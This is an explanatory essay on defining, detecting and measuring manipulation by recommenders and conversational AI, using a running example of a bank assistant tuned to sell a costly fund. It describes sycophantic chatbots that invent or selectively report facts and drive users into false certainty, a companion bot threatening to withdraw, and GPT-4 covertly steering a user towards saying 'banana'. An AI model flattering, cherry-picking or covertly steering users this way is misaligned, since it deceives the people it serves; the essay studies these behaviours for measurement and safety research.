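Dezfouli and colleagues deliberately trained their adversaries to steer people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform could also exploit people while trying to make them happy. In its example, a party host sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

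Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 looks ahead. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For every item consumed, it gives up W, the value of doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which makes system 2 a natural reference reasoner.

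A session has two parts. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and system 1 then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p). If the user visits at all, this gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that system 2 wants ten items and gains 1 from each. As the platform makes its content more moreish, the user's visits change as follows:

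| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer while the user gets less out of them. At p = 10/11 (about 0.909), sessions reach their maximum length and the visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, system 2 foresees a loss, so the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if nothing else about the content changes, the most engaging level of moreishness always leaves the user with zero net value.

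The platform can't observe the right-hand column, and session length alone doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the platform kept p at 0 and held the user's interest for longer, with q = 0.95. Those sessions would also have reached 20 items, but with a net value of 20.

In the moreish case, the user keeps scrolling when system 2 would have stopped, the session is longer because of this, and the user is worse off. The platform meets all three premises without anyone intending it. But an appeal to impulse isn't always bad for the user. If more moreish items are also more enjoyable, with v rising from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user is best off at a moreishness of about 0.68.

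### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote a definition for systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's communication manipulative if it meets these conditions:

1. The person registers something from the system.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system.
3. The response has at least one of these causes: the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person is under pressure because the system will impose a cost if they don't comply.

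The opening clause only requires some communication. Under Kenton and colleagues' separate definition of deception, withholding a signal counts, but their definition of manipulation doesn't mention it.

"Benefits" has a technical meaning here, such as a higher reward or a lower loss (the error that training is meant to reduce). Kenton and colleagues include this clause to separate behaviour that the system's objective encourages from random mistakes. Developers can often look up what they trained a system to do, whereas a biologist has to infer what benefits an animal from its evolutionary fitness. By this standard, selling the expensive fund benefits the bank's assistant because the bank tuned it to favour that fund, even though the commission goes to the bank.

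The alternative causes correspond to the philosophical theories of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Kenton and colleagues joined the causes with "or" because each theory on its own misses familiar cases. Bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states are close to the shortfall premise, but pressure can work even on someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will stop talking to him unless he renews his subscription. If he values the conversations more than the fee, a perfect reasoner with his goals would also renew. The threat is therefore manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition but not under the bounded-rationality schema.

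Their definition requires neither intent nor harm, because they would rather know about all such influence and judge it afterwards. A frightening image of the dangers of smoking could therefore qualify even if it helped the smoker. They admit that the definition may be too broad, since it could include a story that plays on the emotions, a plot twist, or a joke that relies on the listener briefly believing something false. They suggest that some of these might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

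Requiring the reference reasoner to share the person's goals helps with some of these cases. Someone who asks for a joke wants to be surprised, and a reference reasoner with the same goal would also go along with the set-up. The person's reasoning then shows no shortfall, so the joke isn't manipulative. The requirement helps less with a sad story in an appeal for money, where the reader's goals are mixed.

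### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

If manipulation requires a limit in the target's reasoning, nobody can manipulate a perfect reasoner. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) challenge this idea with a simulation. They wanted to explain why some people leave long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. One accountant, for example, began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. A common explanation is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with and validate whatever the user says, which can result from training on user feedback.

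The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot finds two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
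3. The bot reports on one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if the bot has to invent it. Each reply is sycophantic with probability π.
4. She updates her beliefs, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In each conversation, the user started out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever she became at least 99% sure.

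A "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. A fact suggesting danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds on danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A fact suggesting safety divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of one kind over the other matters. Starting from even odds, she needs a surplus of twelve facts suggesting danger to be 99% sure of it. That level of certainty requires odds of 99 to 1, and eleven facts give only 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86, while twelve give 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

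With an impartial bot, the chance that facts pointing to danger ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A bot that is always sycophantic and can invent facts supports whatever the user says first, which makes her more likely to say it again. Half of the users who talk to this second bot end up certain of the falsehood.

A bot that reports only true facts can still mislead a user if it always picks the fact that best fits what she said. If she says "dangerous", it reports a danger fact whenever at least one of its two facts suggests danger, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she says "safe", it reports a danger fact only when both do, which happens (2/5)² = 16% of the time. At 50% confidence these average out to 40%, the same as for an impartial bot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of danger, over half of the reports suggest danger, and she tends to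 drift further from the truth. She could easily pass that point by chance, since three more danger facts than safety facts would take her from 50% to 77%.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often it does so. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and works out both π and the facts about vaccines from what the bot reports. These are the results, compared with an always-impartial bot:

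| | Bot can invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive user** | More spirals at every level of sycophancy from 0.1, rising to half of all users | Fewer spirals than with invention, but still more than with an impartial bot from 0.1 |
| **Informed user** | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5; the rate falls from 0.6 as users detect the flattery | More spirals than with an impartial bot from 0.2 |

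For informed users, the truthful bot was more effective than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of real facts is harder to detect than invented ones.

Still, spirals must be rare among informed users. If a Bayesian user has a correct model of the bot and starts with odds of 1 on a false claim, her odds at every stage average 1 across conversations. They can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to naive users, because their model of the bot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues respond that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

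### Whether the chatbot manipulated anyone

Taken literally, the schema implies that the naive user was not manipulated, because she applied the rules of probability without error and a perfect reasoner with the same assumptions would have reached the same conclusion. There are two main responses.

One answer is that she did fall short, because she had the wrong model of the bot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, trace the problem to the same mistake. In their mathematical model, a Bayesian user goes wrong if she assumes that a chatbot draws its examples from the world when it draws them from her own hypothesis. Across a population of such users, the average belief never moves towards the truth, but each user grows more certain of the hypothesis she started with.

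They also tested this on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot showed another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a bot instructed to confirm guesses. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The task was abstract and had low stakes, and more people dropped out of the random condition. But the results suggest that real people, much like the naive user, don't correct for a chatbot's selection of examples.

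Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on what "the same information" includes. If the reference reasoner knows only what the user knows, it may make the same assumption, in which case the user's reasoning doesn't fall short. If it also knows how chatbots choose their replies, the user does fall short, but the two no longer have the same information. The saver's case raises a similar problem, since she doesn't know that the bank earns a commission. A reasonable compromise is to let the reference reasoner start out unsure about the speaker's motives, like the informed user. Most spirals would then count as exploitation, except the few that the informed user would also fall into.

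The other response is that the bot harmed people without manipulating them. As Chandra and colleagues point out, it has no goal of convincing the user of anything. It only validates each statement the user makes, and the delusion emerges from the exchange. They compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion", a finding from economics that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But the prosecutor wants a conviction, whereas the bot would have supported the truth just as readily if the user had stated it.

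This also matters under Kenton and colleagues' definition. If users reward validation, the system benefits from their approval, but the false belief is a by-product. The question does not arise with Dynamic Reward MDPs, where any departure from what would have happened under inaction counts as influence. For the simulated bot, "harm without manipulation" seems a fair description. That description would be harder to defend for a company that knew about the spirals and kept training for approval.

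The simulation shows that perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that real delusions arise this way. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A version in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the person was the main driver. Over time, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones. Chandra and colleagues' bot has no such memory, since it responds only to the latest opinion. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds back human weaknesses, namely users' own biases and their love of flattery. Its equations produce two stable opinions, one of them delusional, and a user can switch between them.

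### When shortcuts are reasonable

The problem so far has been harm without a shortfall in reasoning. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the opposite problem, that people often skip deliberation without anyone manipulating them. We usually accept what a credible person tells us without checking it. We also rely on recognition, for example when we guess that a city we have heard of is larger than one we haven't, which is rational wherever recognition and size are correlated. If manipulation means bypassing conscious deliberation, a doctor who tells a patient what dose to take is manipulating them. Klenk also thinks the criterion misses some forms of manipulation, since charm and peer pressure don't seem to bypass reason.

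We could relax the standard by comparing the saver with a reasoner who has the same limited time and attention and uses shortcuts that generally work. Taking the doctor's word would then not count as a shortfall in reasoning. But this reasoner might also trust the assistant's confident tone, so the relaxed standard could miss the influence we wanted to identify.

It may be better to ask how well the shortcut works in this conversation compared with elsewhere. Suppose confident advisers are right 80% of the time in general, but the assistant is right only 50% of the time when it speaks confidently about its own bank's fund. Trusting confident advice is still sensible in general, but here the saver gets advice that is right 30 percentage points less often. This comparison doesn't require a perfect reasoner, though it does require a record of how often the assistant is right and a decision about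 which advisers count as "elsewhere".

Klenk also objects to definitions like Kenton and colleagues', which join several criteria with "or". Such a definition can produce the false positives of every criterion it includes, and it leaves designers without a single problem to fix. For instance, a disclaimer may reveal hidden influence but do nothing about influence that bypasses reason.

His own proposal drops the reference reasoner. He argues that influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. He calls this indifference, and it doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. A website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most may end up with a manipulative page without even looking at it. By this criterion, Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic bot is also manipulative,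 even when the user is a perfect Bayesian, because it selects facts to validate the user.

This criterion handles the ideal Bayesian better than the shortfall premise does, but Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI might count as manipulative under it, which would make the label useless. To apply it more selectively, he suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. In the saver's case, someone would have to work out what the system would then have told the saver about the fund.

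## What counts as an action, and what to compare it with, when a system can say anything

Comparing what a system said with what it could have said, as Klenk suggests, requires deciding what counts as one action and what to compare it with. For a news feed, an action is an item from a list and the comparison can be another feed, but neither answer carries over easily to conversation.

### Sentences in context

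The methods for recommenders assign a number to each item or check whether two policies picked the same item. But a conversational model rarely words a reply the same way twice. It might tell the saver that the fund "charges 1.5% a year" or that she would pay "about $300 in the first year" on her $20,000. Both replies report the same fee, although the second may well put more people off, so it isn't obvious whether to count them as one action or two.

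Banning particular sentences doesn't work well, because a sentence's effect depends on its context. For example, "The fund returned 18% in 2021" answers the question if a saver asked for the fund's best year. If she asked whether to move her savings and the reply opens with that sentence, it can anchor her judgment. If the reply then says that the fund has lost money since, the sentence is part of a warning.

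What the reply leaves out matters too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. The bank's assistant could do the same with the fund's record. Suppose its returns over ten years, from best to worst, were 18, 10, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1, −2 and −5%, which average 5%. If the assistant mentions three of these years, it can give 120 different selections, all accurate, with averages ranging from −2% to 12%.

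A filter that checks one sentence at a time would pass all 120, because the sentences don't show which facts were left out. To detect the selection, the filter would need the fund's full record and the conversation so far.

### Four sizes of action

Researchers who train language models to hold conversations also have to decide what counts as one action. They have used at least four units, from a fragment of a word to a whole strategy.

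The smallest unit that can count as an action is the token, the word fragment that a model produces at each step. In *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks for training models over many turns, the state is every token so far and the action is the next one. In its car-dealer task, the model writes the seller's tokens and the environment supplies the buyer's.

At the level of single tokens, the possible actions can be listed again. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible actions at each step, and it gives each one a probability. An auditor could feed the bank's assistant a reply that breaks off at "I would suggest the" and read off the probability that the next word is "managed". If the bank's tuning had raised this from 20% to 70%, the auditor would have good evidence of favouritism. But the auditor couldn't tell from this figure how the assistant argues for the fund,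 and a single token doesn't mislead anyone on its own.

The next unit is the whole reply, or utterance. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) notes that treating each reply as one action creates an "enormous, variable-size action space". Working with tokens alone is also hard, because a conversation can contain thousands of them and it is hard to work out which ones led to the final reward. One token-level method took more than ten days to converge on one of the paper's tasks. *ArCHer* therefore trains one part of the system to learn how valuable a whole reply is for the rest of the conversation, and another to choose tokens that add up to a valuable reply. *ATPO* (2026) models medical consultations in the same two layers.

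Zhou and colleagues' method learns from the replies the model writes, without listing all the possible ones. A penalty for manipulation could work the same way, so the lack of a list is a smaller obstacle than finding a rule that can score any reply for manipulation.

With the fund's record and the transcript, such a rule could catch a reply that mentions only the three best years. It could still miss a case that builds up over several replies, each of which could pass on its own. The assistant might ask the saver in its first reply which investments she regrets missing, mention the 18% year in its third, and remark in its fifth that she seems to hesitate a lot.

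Where one action ends also matters for methods that shorten the horizon. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that if a whole reply is one action and the task has only one turn, the problem reduces to a "contextual bandit", in which the system makes one choice, gets one reward and has no later step to prepare for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims for something similar in longer tasks by rewarding each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but never for what actually happens later. A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response it could react to, which in a conversation would usually be the user's next message.

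An assistant trained like this would gain nothing from raising the saver's regrets early to exploit them later, unless the overseer approved of the plan. But a single long reply can contain the regrets, the 18% year and the recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent bad behaviour within one step, such as sycophancy.

A third option is to classify replies by what they do. According to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), most work on systems for tasks such as booking uses "dialogue acts", which combine a type of act with some values. Telling the saver about the fee would be something like inform(fee = 1.5%).

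*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) applies this idea to persuasion. Its system asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children. At each turn, the system picks one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility, and then finds a suitable sentence in a collection of human conversations. Over five turns, there are 27⁵, or about 14 million, possible sequences of strategies. That is few enough for a computer to search, unlike the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of a hundred tokens.

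Categories like these would let an auditor count how often an assistant makes each kind of statement. The bank's assistant might cite past returns in 80% of its conversations about the bank's own fund and in 20% of those about other funds. But "the fund has averaged 5%" and "the fund returned 18% in 2021" would both count as "cites past returns", even though the difference between an average and a single year's return matters to the saver. The categories also have to suit the subject, and the survey cites work showing that a separate set for every domain becomes unmanageable as the domains multiply. This is a problem for a general-purpose chatbot, which talks about nearly everything.

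Action labels can also hide what a system is trained to do. Zeng and colleagues' reward includes a penalty when people change their minds, and adding it made people in their simulated conversations less likely to back out after agreeing to donate. A policy can avoid this penalty by making people less inclined to reconsider, even if all its acts are labeled "praise-user" or "thank".

The largest unit of action is a whole policy. In *DiPS* (2026), an operator has to persuade residents to evacuate during an emergency. The system has several ready-made policies, such as an empathetic one and a directive one, and at each turn it picks the one that seems most likely to work on the resident.

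An auditor could examine the bank's assistant at this level by having it advise a thousand savers and doing the same with the model from before the bank tuned it. If 60% of savers ended up in the expensive fund with the tuned assistant and 15% with the original, the tuning would have made a large difference. The comparison would include any effect of slow campaigns, because it uses the outcomes of whole conversations. It wouldn't identify which savers the assistant had misled or which sentences had misled them. An average can also hide a policy that targets a few people. If a tenth of the savers were inexperienced, and the tuning raised the rate by 50 percentage points among them but didn't affect the others, the overall rate would rise by only 5 points.

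| Unit of action | What it could show about the bank's assistant | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Tuning made the assistant more likely to name the bank's fund | How the assistant argues for the fund |
| Reply | A misleading choice of years, given the fund's full record | A case that builds up over several replies |
| Type of speech act | The assistant cites past returns far more often than fees | Whether the returns it cites are typical |
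| Policy | More savers end up in the fund than with the untuned model | Which savers it misled, and with which words |

An auditor would probably do best to start with the policy, to see whether there is a problem, and then read individual replies to find out how it arises.

### Causal influence diagrams for language models

The choice of unit also determines what goes in the "decision" box of a causal influence diagram, which researchers have used to find incentives in recommenders. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no such diagram for a language model, but researchers have drawn some since.

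*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal diagram of a chat with GPT-4. The diagram includes the prompt, the model's message, the person's response, and a reward that depends on the response. The paper uses it in a behavioural test for intent, which counts an outcome as intended if the system changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed anyway.

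In one demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When a user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting. If it suggested an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting, this time at a tropical fruit that monkeys love. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

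In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test gives the odd result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The test also depends on deciding whether two replies differ in a way that matters. Ward and colleagues count a change of meaning as a change of policy, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

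An auditor could try the same test on the bank's assistant by adding to the saver's question that she has already moved her money. If the assistant then stopped praising the fund, this would be some evidence that it had praised the fund to get her to move the money. But an honest adviser's answer would also change, because someone who has already moved her money needs different advice. The auditor would therefore have to put both versions of the question to an assistant with no stake in the fund, and compare how the two assistants' answers change.

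Two later papers use the diagrams for other purposes. Farquhar and colleagues use them to prove that their training method removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, though the system can still gain by misleading the person who rates its current step about where that step will lead. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a model draw a diagram of its own task before it acts. With this prompt, GPT-4o refused 47% of a set of risky coding tasks, compared with 31% with an ordinary safety prompt.

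None of these papers measures an incentive to change what real users believe. A diagram for the saver would need a variable between the assistant's message and her response to represent how likely she thinks the fund is to do well. Nobody can observe that belief directly.

### Why silence is not neutral

Even for recommenders, researchers disagree about the baseline. One of the "safe shifts" described earlier was the change a user would undergo if recommendations were random. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think penalising the wrong kinds of change is promising, but find random recommendations an unsatisfactory way to define the right kind.

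The definition of influence for Dynamic Reward MDPs compares a system with one that always does nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice, and advise particular caution about influence in those cases. Conversation is one of them, because silence can also affect the user. If the assistant doesn't answer the saver's question, she might take the silence for a fault or a refusal, or she might ask her brother-in-law, who loves the fund.

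There are at least five other candidates for the baseline:

- **No conversation:** people give their opinion without having asked the assistant anything.
- **An off-topic conversation:** people talk to the same assistant about something else.
- **Static information:** people read a fixed text on the subject.
- **Deliberation:** people study balanced material, discuss it with others and question experts.
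- **The person's own wishes:** the change is compared with the change that the person wanted.

### One assistant, four baselines

Suppose a researcher randomly divides savers into five groups, then asks them all how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that the expensive fund will do better than the index fund. The average is 40 with no leaflet or conversation, 50 after a balanced leaflet, 62 after a one-sided leaflet and 65 after a conversation with the assistant. It is 35 after full disclosure, which means the balanced leaflet plus the facts that the bank earns a commission and has tuned its assistant to favour the fund.

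| Baseline | Shift caused by the assistant | Question that the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation (40) | +25 | How much does it matter that savers can ask this assistant? |
| Balanced leaflet (50) | +15 | How much more does it raise confidence than a fair summary would? |
| One-sided leaflet (62) | +3 | How much more persuasive is it than a sales brochure? |
| Full disclosure (35) | +30 | How far are savers from what they would think if they knew about the commission? |

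The first figure helps predict the total effect of launching the assistant, such as how much money will flow into the fund. It is a poor measure of manipulation because the balanced leaflet alone raises confidence by 10 points. Counting those points against the assistant would treat ordinary information as manipulation.

The +15 comes closer, because it excludes the effect a fair summary would have had anyway. (Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation used a static control of this kind, with information on cards.) But some of the 15 points could come from good reasons that didn't fit in the leaflet, or from a clearer explanation. Someone also has to decide what a balanced leaflet contains.

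The +3 means that replacing the old brochure with an assistant makes matters slightly worse, which a bank or regulator might reasonably want to know. But the figure is small because the brochure is almost as misleading as the assistant, so it is not evidence that the assistant is harmless.

The +30 figure suits a dispute about what an adviser should have disclosed. Savers are 15 points above where the balanced leaflet would have left them, which is itself 15 points above where they would be if they knew about the commission. Choosing between these two baselines again raises the question of whether the reference reasoner should know about the commission.

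The direction of influence can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a second assistant leaves savers at 45. It talks the fund up by 5 compared with no conversation and by 10 compared with full disclosure, but talks it down by 5 compared with the balanced leaflet and by 17 compared with the one-sided leaflet.

The gap between the two assistants is 20 points whichever baseline we use, so a researcher who only wants to know which one pushes the fund harder can compare them directly. But the choice of baseline matters if a developer penalises the size of the shift in either direction. With the one-sided leaflet as the baseline, the first assistant would get a penalty of 3 and the second a penalty of 17, so training would favour the one that pushes the fund.

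An off-topic conversation would probably leave savers close to 40. If it left them at 44, perhaps because a pleasant chat about holidays had made them like the bank more, then 4 of the first assistant's 25 points might have nothing to do with what it said about the fund. This baseline suits research into causes but is less suitable for measuring total influence, because rapport may be one way the assistant persuades, and subtracting it would leave out that part of its influence.

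### Deliberation as a standard

The leaflet's readers can't ask questions, and whoever wrote it decided what was relevant. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a baseline that partly avoids both problems, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and state their opinions again.

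This standard is appealing because people can agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind even if they disagree about which way opinions should move. If conversations with a chatbot move opinions in similar directions, Hewitt and colleagues take that as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable. If the directions differ a lot, someone should find out why.

The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. In the study, 4,088 people in the United States each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The travel group was particularly important because half of the twelve topics concerned chatbots, and simply using a chatbot might change someone's opinion of chatbots.

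People's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0 to 10 scale for the questions about US politics and 1.30 for those about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions but did not appear in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects, even though people rated GPT-5 as clearly less enjoyable than most of the others.

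One result differed from the polls, where deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together. Opinions spread out slightly after the conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chats (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, since a chatbot may agree with people more than a stranger from the other party would, but they didn't test this. The evidence that opinions spread out is also weak, because the increase wasn't significantly different from that in the travel group.

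The results are reassuring about these models under these conditions, but they don't establish that the benchmark can detect manipulation. The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and didn't instruct any of them to manipulate people, so we don't know whether a manipulative model would have failed. Two features of the method suggest that some could pass. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a chatbot that moved people four times as far as the polls did, in the same directions, would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues also compare where people end up, not how they got there, so opinions that moved in the right direction for bad reasons would still count as a match. They acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark.

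They also mention the opposite error, in which a chatbot gives people better information than the poll did and moves them the other way. The polls have their own biases, because experts choose the briefing materials. Polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

For the saver, someone would have to hold a deliberative poll about the fund. It would probably leave people between the balanced leaflet (50) and full disclosure (35), because one of the savers taking part is likely to ask who gets paid. This makes it a better standard than a leaflet that omits the commission. But a poll is expensive and covers a fixed set of questions, while people ask chatbots about almost anything. Deliberation therefore suits a small number of important public questions better than one person's choice of fund.

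### How people want to change

All of these baselines compare a person with other people, or with herself in other circumstances. The remaining baseline is what she wants for herself. Ashton and Franklin use the term "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gave this person a taste for mushrooms would cause a large but welcome shift in preference.

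People also have preferences about how they change. The saver might want to become bolder with money by learning how markets work, but not by being told that she is timid. Ashton and Franklin call these "preference-change preferences", and they propose that a system should ask for consent before it shows someone something likely to change them. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. This would be harder for a conversational model, because it would have to predict the effect of a reply before sending it. The request for consent would also be a message that influences the person.

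Wishes of this kind could help separate cases like those of Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whose AI trainer nudged her off the couch. The earlier formulas gave them identical scores, but Diana may have wanted to change and Bob did not. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express this directly, because a person in each cognitive state scores only the system's actions and not the move from one state to another, so they suggest scoring those moves too. The scores Bob and Diana gave in their original states would then differ, but Bob the conspiracy theorist would presumably approve of his conversion, so someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or later Bob's score counts.

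This baseline works better for changes in what people want than for changes in what they believe. The saver may well wish to worry less about losses, but she is unlikely to wish for a particular level of confidence in the fund, such as 65, because she presumably wants her confidence to match the fund's prospects. For beliefs, asking people what they want therefore mostly leads back to balanced information or full disclosure. The two kinds of baseline can also be combined. If the saver asked for help in becoming bolder, an assistant that made her more comfortable with risk would have done what she wanted, unless it did so by hiding the commission.

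In practice, someone has to ask users what they want. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues suggested that a platform could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of that change. They add that a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers, and that it shouldn't grant some wishes.

The system can also influence the answers. Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could first change someone's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full consent. Over a few months, the bank's assistant might persuade the saver that she would like to be someone who takes chances. Every later nudge towards the expensive fund would then be one she had asked for. The bank could guard against this by recording her wishes before the first conversation, but it would then hold her to them even if she later changed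 her mind for good reasons, much as the initial-reward objective kept Derek a poet.

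## Measuring changes of belief in conversation

A researcher also needs a record of what the saver thought before and after the conversation, whichever baseline they choose. For recommenders, this record was a list of preferences the platform estimated from clicks. A conversation about savings mainly changes what someone believes, so beliefs are the obvious replacement for preferences.

Beliefs are easier to work with than preferences in one way, because a researcher can check the saver's estimate against the fund's record. But a question about belief covers a single proposition, whereas the list of preferences covered every item in the catalogue. Each new click also tested that list, while no established rule predicts from the saver's answer what she will do with her $20,000.

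### Four ways to record a belief

The simplest method is to ask for one number before and after the conversation, such as the saver's confidence in the fund from 0 to 100. Most experiments do something like this, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the change in such a rating from the transcript.

A saver who has studied the fund for a week and thinks its chances are even would answer 50, and so would one who has never heard of it. A second rating, of how sure each saver is about her first answer, would distinguish them. It would also show if an assistant had left a saver at 50 but made her much surer of that answer. The two ratings don't always change together. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talking to a manipulative chatbot moved 15.3 points towards its goal on average, while people who also saw warnings about its tactics moved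 3.3. The warnings had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their final beliefs.

A third option is a network of linked beliefs. Suppose a saver thinks there is a 40% chance that the fund's managers are skilled. If they are, she gives the fund a 70% chance of beating the index fund, and if they aren't, 20%. Her overall confidence is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The assistant could raise this to 0.65 by convincing her that the managers are almost certainly skilled:

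0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

Or it could leave her opinion of the managers alone and persuade her that fees hardly matter, which improves the fund's chances in both cases:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65

The single rating rises by 25 points in both cases. But a saver who has stopped worrying about fees may buy other expensive products, while one who merely admires these managers probably won't. Measuring how beliefs are linked can take a great many questions. A full description of how ten yes-or-no beliefs depend on one another can require 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers, so in practice researchers ask about a few related beliefs and don't measure how those beliefs are linked.

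Finally, a researcher can observe what people do when acting means giving something up, such as part of their payment for taking part. This discourages careless answers, but a choice alone doesn't show whether the saver's beliefs or her preferences have changed.

### The usual formula

With one rating before the conversation and one after it, the usual measure is

belief shift = d × (after − before)

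where d is +1 if the system argued for the proposition and −1 if it argued against it. A positive shift therefore always means that the person moved the way the system was pushing. If the bank's assistant takes a saver from 40 to 65, the shift is +25. If a rival assistant argues against the fund and takes her from 40 to 30, the shift is −1 × (30 − 40) = +10. Researchers then average over people and, if they have a control group, subtract its average.

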